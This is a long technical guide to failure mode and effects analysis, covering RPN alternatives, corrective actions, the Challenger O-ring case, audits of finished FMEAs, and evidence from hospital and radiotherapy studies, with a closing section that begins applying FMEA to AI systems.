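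There is also little evidence that AP saves work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings, spread evenly over the scales. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, and acting on High and Medium priorities would have required 5,275, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acting only on High priorities would have required 3,199, but a higher RPN threshold would also have shortened the list. More usefully, the simulation showed that the two methods select different failures. Of the simulated sets, 625 were rated Low but had an RPN of at least 100, and 249 were rated High but had an RPN below 100. Ratings in real worksheets aren't evenly spread, so these counts don't predict what a company would find.

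AP doesn't fully rank the failures either. In Barsalou's matrix, 322 of the 1,000 combinations are rated High, and a team with 60 High rows still has to choose which to address first. Car suppliers may have no choice of method, although according to Barsalou, the J1739 standard still allows the RPN after SAE International (2021) added AP to it.

### The Veterans Affairs hazard score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses shorter scales in its version for healthcare, known as HFMEA. The team rates severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and probability from 1 (remote) to 4 (frequent), then multiplies them into a **hazard score** of up to 16. There is no detection rating. Instead, the team takes each failure through a decision tree:

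1. Is the hazard score at least 8? If so, go to question 3.
2. If not, is this a single-point weakness, a step whose failure alone would make the process fail? If it isn't, stop.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the problem so obvious that people will notice it before it does harm? If so, stop. Otherwise, plan an action.

On these scales, the omitted dose might score 2 × 4 = 8, the outdated weight 3 × 3 = 9 and the ignored blood result 3 × 2 = 6. The ignored result scores below 8 but stays in the analysis under question 2, because changing the next dose is the last step that can protect the patient. All three failures need action because none has a control that works every day of the week and none is obvious in time.

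Multiplying the two ratings has the same mathematical fault as the RPN. The fault matters less here because the score decides only which question comes next, and because people can agree more easily on four levels than on ten. Asking whether an effective control exists is also probably better than asking for a detection rating, since people have to name the control and say when it works. The method doesn't rank the failures that reach the end of the tree.

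### Expected loss

Expected loss answers the trade-off question directly. The team multiplies how often a failure happens by the chance that it causes harm and by the size of that harm. Detection has no separate rating because good controls reduce the chance of harm. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, treats the ambiguity of the RPN as a major limitation of FMEA and looks at economic impact instead. A hospital might count extra days of care, as in these invented figures:

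| Failure | Times a year | Chance of harm | Extra days if harmed | Expected extra days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted dose | 12 | 2% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Outdated weight | 1 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Ignored blood result | 1/3 | 50% | 30 | 5 |

Ranked by expected loss, the omitted dose comes last, although it has twice the RPN of the others. If 5 per cent of missed doses did harm instead of 2 per cent, its expected loss would be 6 days and it would come first. The ranking therefore depends on how often a missed dose harms a patient, so the team needs to find that out next.

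Expected loss also lets a team compare the benefit of an action with its cost. Its main weakness is the choice of unit. Measuring loss in extra hospital days leaves out a patient who goes home on time with permanent hearing loss, and a price for that hearing loss would be hard to agree on. A rare disaster can also have the same expected loss as a frequent nuisance, so deaths and permanent injuries are better reported separately.

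### Fuzzy and multi-criteria methods

Researchers have proposed many other replacements for the RPN. Fuzzy methods let a rating belong partly to two categories. A detection rating of 6 might count as mostly "moderate" and partly "poor", and rules such as "if severity is high and detection is poor, priority is high" produce a score. Priority then changes gradually as ratings change, instead of jumping between levels as it does in a table like AP. But with five categories on each of the three scales, someone has to write rules to cover 125 combinations, and few people on a ward could check the result.

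Multi-criteria methods let a team weight the scales. A simple one measures how far each failure is from the worst possible ratings of 10, 10 and 10. With equal weights, the omitted dose is closest to the worst and the other two are nearly tied, much as with the RPN. If severity counts three times as much as each of the other scales, the order becomes ignored blood result, outdated weight, omitted dose. This helps the team see how its priorities affect the order. However, measuring distances assumes that the steps on each scale are equal, so the objection about ordinal ratings still applies.

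*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) avoids this by using qualitative ratings without turning them into arbitrary numbers. More recent work, such as *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024), tries to rank failures under uncertainty. These methods can process uncertain judgements more carefully, but a team can't use them to find out how often its nurses miss a dose.

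### Which method to use

Expected loss is the best choice when the team has failure counts, a known exposure and records of what happened after the failures. For hardware with good failure-rate data, the criticality number serves much the same purpose within each severity class. In both cases, the team should give a range for each uncertain input and check whether the ranking changes within those ranges.

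When data are poor, as in most hospitals and for new products, AP or the Veterans Affairs decision tree is a better choice than the RPN because neither depends on small differences between multiplied ratings. AP suits manufacturing, where people know its scales, and the decision tree suits care processes. If a customer or regulator insists on the RPN, the team can move each doubtful rating up and down by one point and treat any rows that change places in the ranking as tied.

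When there are no data on how often failures occur, the team should rank them by severity and write "unknown" for occurrence, since a made-up rating of 1 can remove a failure from the list. Among failures of equal severity, those with no working control come first. Cheap fixes can go ahead without a ranking, but before making an expensive one, the team may need to count how often the failure occurs. The Department of Defense expected contractors to start with broad probability levels and calculate criticality numbers as data became available. Other teams can do the same row by row, since a single worksheet often has good data for some failures and none for others.

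## Eliminating failures and checking that the action worked

After ranking the rows, the team decides what to do about the ones at the top. The easiest actions to agree on, such as a reminder or a training session, are usually the least reliable because they work only while people remember them. The team should first look for changes that would still work on a busy night with temporary staff.

### The order of preference

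The table lists the kinds of action from most to least preferable, with examples for the omitted antibiotic dose.

| Kind of action | Example | Rating it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard or the need for the function | End the course as soon as the patient no longer needs the drug | None; the row no longer applies to doses that nobody has to give |
| Design out the cause | Use one electronic chart that follows the patient to every ward, so that nobody fills in a transfer form | Occurrence, down to 1 for this cause |
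| Make the cause rarer | Add a space for the last dose to the transfer form | Occurrence |
| Limit the effect | Choose a drug that stays in the blood longer, so that one missed dose matters less | Severity |
| Improve detection | Check charts for blank boxes every four hours | Detection |
| Warn or train | Remind nurses to ask about the last dose | Occurrence or detection, slightly, if a count confirms it |

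The team should start at the top and move down only when an action is impossible or too expensive. Sometimes it makes sense to take two actions at once. If an electronic chart would take two years to buy and install, the hospital can print a new form next week, as long as the electronic chart stays on the list with a date.

*Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (National Research Council, 1988), an audit that followed the loss of the shuttle Challenger, describes the broader categories NASA used for the Space Shuttle. NASA called a hazard "eliminated" once engineers had removed its source, and "controlled" once they had dealt with it through a design change, a safety or warning device, a new procedure or a limit on operation. A hazard they could not feasibly eliminate or control was an "accepted risk". The "controlled" category is too broad for an FMEA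 because it includes both redesigned parts and warning lights, so the worksheet should describe the action itself.

Severity rarely falls unless the design changes. A better form makes a missed dose rarer, and an extra check makes it easier to catch, but a patient who goes without the drug is in as much danger as before. A kettle base that chars without catching fire would reduce severity, because the end effect would be a ruined kettle instead of a house fire. Teams sometimes lower the severity rating because a new control makes the harm less likely. This counts the same benefit twice, since they have already lowered the occurrence or detection rating for it.

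### A long list in two intensive care units

Few teams can act on every failure mode they list. Yousefinezhadi and colleagues studied two intensive care units in Tehran and had the teams treat any failure with an RPN of 100 or more as unacceptable. 18 of the 378 failure modes in hospital A (5 per cent) and 42 of the 184 in hospital B (23 per cent) met that threshold.

The researchers describe this threshold of 100 as 90 per cent reliability, presumably because it is a tenth of the highest possible RPN. The figure does not mean that the process works nine times out of ten. The number of failures judged unacceptable was also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Ten of hospital A's 18 unacceptable failures scored between 100 and 109, so a threshold of 110 would have left only eight.

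The hospitals also seem to have calculated their scores differently. Seven of hospital A's ten highest RPNs, including its top score of 163, can't be the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they are probably averages of several people's ratings. All of hospital B's top ten can be. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which may explain part of the difference between the two lists. The researchers suggest other reasons, such as more admissions at hospital B or its role as a teaching hospital, but say these need more research.

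A cutoff based on RPN alone can also exclude a serious failure. On the scales these teams used, a failure with a severity of 10 that happened once in two years and that staff caught 70 to 80 per cent of the time would score 10 × 3 × 3 = 90.

For the failures above the threshold, the teams looked for causes and sorted them into technical, organisational, human and other causes. In both hospitals the highest-ranked failure was that nurses washed their hands inadequately before clearing a patient's airway by suction. The causes included a bad-smelling sanitiser, nothing to dry hands on, poor training and a lack of monitoring. In hospital B, nurses not washing their hands at all ranked fourth, with many of the same causes, so better sanitiser and a supply of paper towels would help with both failures. Grouping failures by cause is a good way to turn a long list into a short programme. It also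 shows where training won't help, such as when nurses have no time to wash their hands.

The paper describes ten failures, five from each hospital. The recommended strategy was to reduce occurrence in all ten, to also improve detection in four, and to reduce severity in only one. However, "reduce occurrence" is an aim, so a hospital can't check whether anyone has carried it out. The paper names no owners or dates and reports no completed actions or new ratings.

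Yousefinezhadi and colleagues also cite a study by Song and colleagues, who used FMEA to improve hand washing in an intensive care unit for newborns and measured the result. The hand-washing rate was 50.3 per cent in the three months before the changes and 84.0 per cent from January 2009 to September 2011. Other changes in the unit may have contributed, but an improvement measured over almost three years is unlikely to be just brief enthusiasm after a training session.

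### Carrying one row through

The omitted dose had an RPN of 336. The completed action record for it might look like this, again with invented details:

| Entry | Omitted dose after a ward transfer |
|---|---|
| Action 1 | Add the times of the last dose and the next dose to the transfer form; nurses from both wards sign it |
| Owner and date | Ward manager, in use by 1 March |
| Action 2 | Check every chart for blank boxes every four hours instead of only at midnight |
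| Owner and date | Senior nurse on each shift, from 1 March |
| Proof of effect | Pharmacist counts doses due and doses missed after transfers, for 12 months before and 12 months after 1 March |
| Old rating | Severity 7, occurrence 8, detection 6; RPN 336 |
| New rating | Severity 7, occurrence 4, detection 3; RPN 84 |

Severity stays at 7 because neither action changes what a missed dose does to a patient. On the ward's scale, the new occurrence rating means a dose is missed about once a year instead of once a month, and the new detection rating means somebody usually notices in time.

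On 1 March these new ratings are only predictions, so the team should record them as a target and keep 336 as the current RPN until the pharmacist has counted the missed doses. Suppose 12 of the 600 doses due were missed in the year before the change (2 per cent), and one of 500 in the year after, when there were fewer transfers (0.2 per cent). The number of omissions fell by a factor of 12, but the rate fell by only a factor of ten, because fewer doses were due. Without the number of doses due, the team would have credited the whole drop in omissions to the new form.

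The pharmacist should count missed doses from the charts, checking whether each blank box was a missed dose or only a missing signature. Incident reports are a poor substitute because staff report so few of their errors. If the new form came with a campaign to encourage reporting, the number of reports might rise while missed doses fell.

A short count can also mislead. If the form made no difference and omissions continued at an average of one a month, the ward would still have a 37 per cent chance of a month with none and a 5 per cent chance of three such months in a row. Even a full year with one omission leaves the rate uncertain, since a ward that averaged almost five a year would have a 5 per cent chance of having no more than one. An occurrence rating of 4 is the best estimate, but the pharmacist should keep counting.

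The detection rating needs its own evidence, because one omission is not enough to show how well the four-hourly check works. The pharmacist could add charts for invented patients, with 20 missing doses among them, and count how many the nurses find in time. If they found 15 or 16, a rating of 3 would be reasonable. If they found 10, the rating should be 5, which would make the RPN 140.

The team must also ask how its actions could fail. Suppose a nurse gives the dose but forgets to record it, and the patient then changes wards. At the next check, another nurse sees the blank box and gives the dose again. The midnight check carried the same risk, but nurses now look for blank boxes six times a day, sometimes soon after the first dose. The drug can damage the kidneys, so this failure mode needs its own row. One remedy is to require nurses to call the previous ward before giving a dose that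 seems to have been missed. The pharmacist can count double doses in the same audit.

### The Space Shuttle booster joint

An FMEA can correctly identify a failure that nobody then eliminates. The best-known example is a joint in the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which failed on 28 January 1986, destroying Challenger and killing its seven crew. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, the second as a backup for the first. A layer of putty protected the O-rings from hot gas.

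The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the problem to a test in 1977. When engineers filled a motor case with water at high pressure, the joint opened, although the design analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. The manufacturer, Thiokol, did not believe the movement would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

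In November 1980 NASA put the joint on its critical items list, which came out of its FMEAs. It assigned the joint to category 1R, for parts that had a backup but could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle if both the part and its backup failed. But NASA acknowledged in the same entry that it could not verify that the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. In December 1982, after further tests, it moved the joint to category 1, which meant that a single failure could be fatal. The new entry correctly identified the failure mode as leakage at the joint and the effect as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

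NASA's rules required such systems to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. The joint did not meet this requirement, so NASA waived the requirement. The Presidential Commission found that the Shuttle programme manager approved the change of category after a telephone conversation with the booster manager, without a meeting of the board that controlled the programme's requirements. Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

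To keep a critical item, engineers had to write a justification called a retention rationale. For the joint, they cited successful tests and flights, and 1,076 joints tested on the Titan III rocket, which had a similar design. The National Research Council notes that they omitted the differences between the two designs, a failure during a pressure test and the damage to an O-ring on the second Shuttle flight. They also did not update the rationale when later flights came back with more damage. In the Council's view, NASA used these documents to justify accepting existing designs and made little effort to find creative ways to eliminate failures.

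NASA could not have redesigned everything on the list, and some accepted risk is unavoidable in a spacecraft. Before the accident there were 2,369 items in categories 1 and 1R, and a re-examination raised the number to 4,686, partly because new rules required analysis of individual components. But NASA's instructions gave all these items equal importance, however likely they were to fail, which made it harder for senior managers to concentrate on the worst. The Council recommended that NASA consider probability, set objective criteria for waivers and have someone independent evaluate each rationale.

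A waiver should also include a condition that ends it. In February 1985, engineers predicted that hot gas would erode the main O-ring in the booster's nozzle joint by no more than 0.070 inches (1.8 mm). After a flight that April, they found 0.171 inches (4.3 mm) of erosion and concluded that the ring had never sealed. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally bars flying until someone resolves or explains the problem. The booster manager waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, whereas the joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments. Each flight that landed safely with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more acceptable.

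The joint's leak check is also an example of a detection step that probably made the failure more likely. Before a launch, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings at ignition. In the nozzle joints, O-rings were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100, and 88 per cent at 200. NASA had also changed the type of putty and other procedures, so pressure may not explain the whole increase, but the Presidential Commission considered it a likely cause. On an FMEA worksheet, raising the pressure would have improved the detection rating but worsened the occurrence rating.

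### The reporting and corrective-action loop

A FRACAS, the kind of system many companies use to track failures, keeps a problem open until someone has corrected the cause and verified the correction. NASA had a system for tracking problems, but it broke down at every step of the loop:

| Step | On the antibiotic ward | What happened with the booster joints |
|---|---|---|
| Report the failure | Nurse records each missed dose, with the time and ward | After a rule change in 1983, Marshall no longer had to report flight safety problems to the Shuttle programme office |
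| Find the cause and any pattern | Pharmacist compares omissions with doses due | Nobody analysed the trend in O-ring damage |
| Correct the cause | Hospital changes the transfer form | Thiokol was still testing possible solutions in December 1985 |
| Verify the correction | Pharmacist counts for a year | Managers accepted higher leak-check pressure as a remedy, although all four nozzle joints already checked that way had erosion |
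| Close the problem | Someone outside the ward agrees that the count supports the new rating | Staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch |
| Update the FMEA | Team changes the ratings and adds the double dose | The retention rationale stayed as it was in 1982 |

The closure began with a request from NASA to clear long-open problems. Brian Russell of Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, though he knew his colleagues were still working on a solution. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's booster managers testified that they had rejected the closure and that the staff who ran the tracking system had entered it by mistake. Either way, the problem did not come up as an open constraint at the review before the launch.

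If a problem has been open for six months, the system should send it to a more senior manager instead of making it easier to close. The person who closes the problem should be independent of the people whose work it delays. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw Shuttle hardware development.

The loop also has to include a record of how often things go right. On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers considered whether cold weather had contributed to O-ring damage, but they compared only the flights that had damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, but only three incidents in 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. The joint temperature for Challenger's last launch was 31°F (about −1°C).

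Every closed report should lead to a change in the worksheet or a note explaining why none is needed. The team can decide in advance when to reopen a row. For the omitted dose, three omissions in any 12 months would be a sensible trigger, because that is more frequent than even an occurrence rating of 5 covers.

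## Judging a finished FMEA

A finished FMEA may be judged by a customer, a regulator or a safety manager from another department, who usually missed the meetings and has to decide from documents whether the analysis is good enough to rely on. A tidy worksheet is weak evidence, because a team can fill every cell from memory. A sensible order is to check the existing rows, look for missing ones, and then go and see whether anyone carried out the actions.

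### Tracing rows back to evidence

The assessor needs the whole analysis, not just the ten highest-ranked rows. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that 62 radiotherapy studies varied widely in what they reported. It recommends making the full analysis available, and an assessor can ask for the same documents: the process map, every failure mode with its ratings, the threshold for action, the remedies, and the ratings expected afterwards.

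The assessor next picks every row with a severity of 9 or 10, plus a random sample of the rest. For each row, the assessor asks where the failure mode came from, what count and exposure support the occurrence rating, and who can demonstrate the control. The team's judgement is an acceptable source if the worksheet labels it that way, but a rating copied from another hospital is not acceptable. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against even comparing RPNs between sites.

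A clean sample gives only limited reassurance. If the assessor traces 20 random rows from a long worksheet and finds evidence for all of them, up to 14 per cent of the worksheet's rows could still lack evidence (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

The date of an FMEA matters too. Shebl and colleagues point out that FMEA results in hospitals are short-lived because guidelines and equipment change and junior doctors who took part move to other hospitals.

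### Looking for missing failures

The assessor can now take incident reports that the team has not seen, preferably ones filed after the FMEA was finished, and check whether each matches a row. Reports that the team used to write its list will match automatically, so they can't be used to test it.

Two people should do the matching separately, because it takes more judgement than it seems to. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two lists of risks from the same clinic. The two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first, and both found pairs that overlapped only in part, so they added a category for partial matches. Vague rows also match too easily. A row that says "wrong dose" would match dozens of different reports without helping anyone prevent them. If every report matches a row, the assessor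 should look again at how broadly the team worded its rows.

An assessor can also ask someone who knows the work, but was not on the team, to list failures for one or two steps before seeing the worksheet. The assessor should arrange time for this, because few of the people Shebl and colleagues emailed replied.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures the team missed. Suppose the team has 40 failures for these steps and the outsider lists 20, 10 of which are also on the team's list. The team found half of the outsider's failures. If it found half of all failures, there are about 80, and it has missed 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that every failure is equally easy to think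 of. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the real total is probably higher.

### Ratings just below the threshold

Shebl and colleagues warn that a team can start trying to lower its RPNs instead of protecting patients. If the team must act on every RPN of 100 or more, a cluster of RPNs just below 100 may be a sign of this.

However, a worksheet filled in honestly can also have such a cluster. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 78 give an RPN from 80 to 99 and only 42 give one from 100 to 119. If the ratings were spread evenly, there would be almost twice as many rows just below 100 as just above it. Earlier drafts are better evidence, because the assessor can look for rows that dropped below the threshold between drafts and ask what the team had learned in the meantime.

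It also helps to ask whether the team chose its RPN threshold before or after seeing its scores. There is no standard threshold, so a team that has seen its scores can choose one based on how many failure modes it wants to address. Of the 26 studies in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review that used an RPN threshold, ten set it below 100 and six set it at 150 or above.

### Confirming the actions

For each important row, the assessor should go and see the action in use. On the antibiotic ward, the assessor would ask a night nurse to show the new transfer form and ask the pharmacist for the counts of missed doses before and after the change. An action that nobody can demonstrate is still open, even if the worksheet lists it as complete.

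The assessor should also consider the kinds of action the team chose. In the radiotherapy review, 62 per cent of studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54 per cent recommended checks and 44 per cent recommended training. Very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error. Most remedies added to the department's work, and no study discussed dropping a check aimed at a low-ranked failure. Yet one aim of the American guidance that brought FMEA to many radiotherapy departments was to make quality checks more efficient. If a worksheet only adds checks, the assessor should ask who will do them on a busy day and what those people will stop doing.

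### Would another team get the same result?

The two English hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotic process also provide a test of repeatability. They worked in parallel and followed the same steps. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, an article for medical laboratories, sets out the results from Shebl and colleagues' companion study:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
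| Failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |
| Five highest-ranked failures | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The researchers calculated the 17 per cent overlap in failures from all 100 entries. If each shared failure is counted once, the teams found 83 different failures, 20 per cent of which were on both lists. Each team found only about a third of the failures on the other's list. The ecologists' method gives an estimate of roughly 147 failures in total, so the two teams together would have found just over half.

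The disagreement about priorities is more serious for a hospital with a limited budget. A manager would have started with five failures if given the first team's worksheet and five others if given the second's. Only nine of the 56 different recommendations appeared on both teams' lists.

This comparison involved only two teams, with 14 members in total. Their hospitals belonged to the same trust and used the same drugs, so the real risks are unlikely to have differed as much as the rankings did, though the hospitals may have had different problems and both rankings could be partly right. The teams agreed far more on their process maps than on their lists or scores, so an assessor can trust a team's description of the work more than its ranking.

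Repeating every FMEA would take a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate by Shebl and her colleagues that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 hours. A quicker test is to have a second group list and rate the failures for a single step. If its top failures differ from the first team's, the organisation should count how often the failures occur before spending money on the first team's priorities.

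### How well FMEAs predict incidents

The antibiotic teams missed nine of 22 reported incidents, and radiotherapy departments have had similar results. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) covers the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims high doses at small tumours. The team included doctors, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* covers the British lung cancer centre, which used seven people and 29.5 hours of staff time. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* reports the third comparison, from a German department.

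| Department | Failure modes listed | Relevant incident reports | Reports the team had not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 63 | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| British | 36 | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| German | 23 | 133 | 42 (32%) |

*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another radiotherapy study in which the share was 42 per cent. An FMEA with no matching row for a third of new reports is therefore fairly typical, and the seriousness of the missing failures matters more than how many there are.

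Yang and colleagues found that the 13 failures their team missed were significantly less severe than those it had listed, and all had RPNs in the lower half. They say the FMEA missed 17 per cent of failures, but that is 13 out of all 76 failures from either source, including 43 that nobody had reported. An earlier conference abstract of the study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), adds that the incident system had rated three of the 13 as severe or critical, which is not trivial even if the missed failures were mild on average.

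The German comparison is the best test of prediction because the reports came in after the FMEA, over 15 months. Staff reported problems on a screen with a button for each listed failure mode and another for a new issue. This probably raised the FMEA's score, since pressing an existing button is easier than describing something new. The score also depends heavily on one failure mode. Of the 91 reports that matched the list, 68 concerned healthy organs that someone had left out, mislabelled or outlined wrongly on a scan. Excluding those 68, the team had foreseen only 23 of the remaining 65 reports, or 35 per cent.

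The department used the unmatched reports to add 16 failure modes. Their RPNs were not detectably lower than those of the original 23, although with such small groups the test could have missed a moderate difference. The highest, 320, was for an administrator who mistypes a returning patient's details, fails to find the old record and creates a second one. This differs from the American result, so an assessor can't assume that whatever a team overlooked is minor.

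Twelve of the original 23 failure modes never appeared in a report. They may still belong in the FMEA, which is supposed to include serious failures that have not happened yet. Incident reports can therefore reveal missing failure modes much more easily than they can show that an unreported entry is wrong.

### FMEA and structured what-if questions

The Structured What If Technique (SWIFT) is a quicker way to find risks. A facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong, with questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

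Potts and colleagues compared SWIFT with the Veterans Affairs version of FMEA at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A separate group used each method, made up of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same two facilitators ran both sessions on one day, using the same diagram of the service's tasks.

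| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' time, without lunch | 10 person-hours | 27.5 person-hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Found by this group only | 33 | 42 |

(The matches differ by one because a single risk on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other.)

The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including losing track of patients who miss appointments, had no match at all. Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seems less effective, partly because its participants said it had not identified new hazards. But their table of answers shows that all five SWIFT participants said it had.

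The larger problem is that the two groups contained different people. Counting partial matches as half, each group found about a third of the other's risks. The overlap between the two antibiotic teams was almost the same, even though they used the same method. Much of the difference between SWIFT and FMEA may therefore have come from the participants. If so, two or three short SWIFT sessions, each with different people, could find more risks than one long FMEA for the same staff time. Nobody tested that here, and the FMEA group also spent some of its time rating the risks.

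Both groups missed problems that the service already knew about from investigations, interviews and board meetings, mainly poor communication with family doctors and other services. Neither group mentioned hygiene and needle safety, or that the electronic record might differ from the patient's paper copy. Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's direct control. An assessor should therefore compare what the FMEA covers with the problems found in past investigations, since a second method that uses the same diagram is likely to have the same gaps.

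### FMEA and STPA

Six of the 62 studies in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review used STPA, and one of those also used FMEA. In that study, published in 2016, Pawlicki and colleagues analysed stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams of radiation at a small target. Their FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of which had an RPN above 300. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could lead to them, but no ranking.

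These totals don't show that STPA is more thorough, because the two methods count different units. One unsafe action can have many scenarios, just as one failure mode can have many causes. A fair comparison would match the hazards, count those that only one method found and record the hours spent on each method, as Potts and colleagues did for SWIFT. The review gives only the totals. Hindmarsh and colleagues say that the methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies, which is a reason to use both on a dangerous system. Because STPA doesn't rank its scenarios, a team with 472 of them still needs a way to decide where to start.

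### What FMEA misses by design

Some omissions come from hurried work or a badly chosen team, but others come from the method itself, and even a better team would have trouble avoiding them.

An FMEA tends to miss **harm without a failed part**, as with the kettle whose lid is open. Suppose a family doctor correctly prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, and the clinic correctly sets the warfarin dose from the information it has. Both have done their jobs, but the patient may bleed. A team could catch this by giving someone the function of telling the clinic about new drugs, but it would have to know about the danger already to write that function.

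**Combinations of failures** are too numerous for a worksheet, so teams consider one failure at a time. A list of 50 failure modes has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. At the Finnish hospital teams' pace of 24 minutes each, the pairs alone would take 490 hours of meetings.

**Wrong requirements** are the hardest of the three to find, because failure is defined in the worksheet as not meeting the requirements. Suppose a hospital's rule is to give an antibiotic to everyone every 24 hours. In a patient with weak kidneys, the drug leaves the blood slowly, so doses given on time build up. The guide words would lead the team to consider late, missing and incorrect doses, but not a dose that followed the rule and should not have been given. To find this failure, somebody has to question the rule itself, using studies of patients or advice from a specialist.

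Defenders of FMEA can fairly reply that it was never meant to work alone. The American radiotherapy guidance combines it with fault trees, which deal with combinations of failures, and of the 11 studies in the review that used fault trees, nine also used FMEA. The reply is good enough if someone has done the other analysis, it covers the gap in question, and its findings led to changes in the design or process, so the assessor should ask to see that analysis.

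The reply often fails because there was no second method. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies, 49 used only one. It also fails when the second method starts from the same incomplete map, as in the London clinic. And it doesn't justify overlooking omitted doses, as the antibiotic teams did, since a missed dose is a single failure at a single step.

### Whether FMEA prevents accidents

None of these studies shows that FMEA lowers the rate of accidents. They compare lists with other lists or with incident reports, and a team can write an excellent list without preventing any accidents. Potts and colleagues say the ideal test would be whether safety improves after the analysis and the resulting changes, but that it would be difficult to separate the analysis's effect from everything else. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that many radiotherapy studies did not clearly report the impact of their analysis.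 *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, a review of FMEA's use on hospital wards, describes a study in newborn intensive care that carried out every step but did not report the effects.

When researchers do measure a change, it is often in how staff work. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* reports that after a hospital introduced FMEA in April 2024, staff sent more samples to the laboratory before starting antibiotics. This is useful because the results help doctors choose the right drug. But it doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed, and a rise over time in one hospital could have other causes.

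*Application research of sensory control management in operating room* acknowledges the same weakness. It compared one centre before and after an FMEA, so it could not rule out the effects of other changes over time or of people working more carefully when they are being studied. One of its measures, the share of surgical instruments that staff had prepared properly for cleaning, rose from 70.8 to 87.5 per cent, but the sample was only 24 and the difference was not statistically significant. Incident counts would not solve the problem, because the number of reported incidents does not always reflect outcomes, as *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* notes.

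In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign hospitals to do an FMEA now or later, then count injuries in patients' records. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose one patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm from a treatment and an FMEA would halve this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 patients in each group, and more because patients in the same hospital share staff and procedures. A single hospital can't run such a trial, but it can measure whether a particular failure became rarer after a particular action. An assessor should give more weight to that measurement than to the fact that the hospital did an FMEA.

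## Finding evidence of how AI systems fail

An FMEA of an AI system needs the same kinds of evidence as an FMEA of a kettle or a hospital ward, but that evidence is scarcer and goes out of date sooner. A kettle switch made next year will be much like this year's, so a handbook can list its failure rate. No such handbook exists for AI models, because developers keep replacing them and because each company adds its own instructions, documents and software tools, which also affect how a model behaves. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a change to any of these can invalidate earlier test results.

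Copies of a model also tend to fail together because they have the same weaknesses. A single unusual document could cause a thousand copies to fail at around the same time, whereas switches wear out one at a time.

### What ten incidents mean

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices, and the agent has paid ten invoices twice. The failure rate is 1 in 100 if it has processed 1,000 invoices, but 1 in 100,000 if it has processed 1,000,000. At 500 invoices a day, the company would average five duplicate payments a day at the first rate and one every 200 days at the second.

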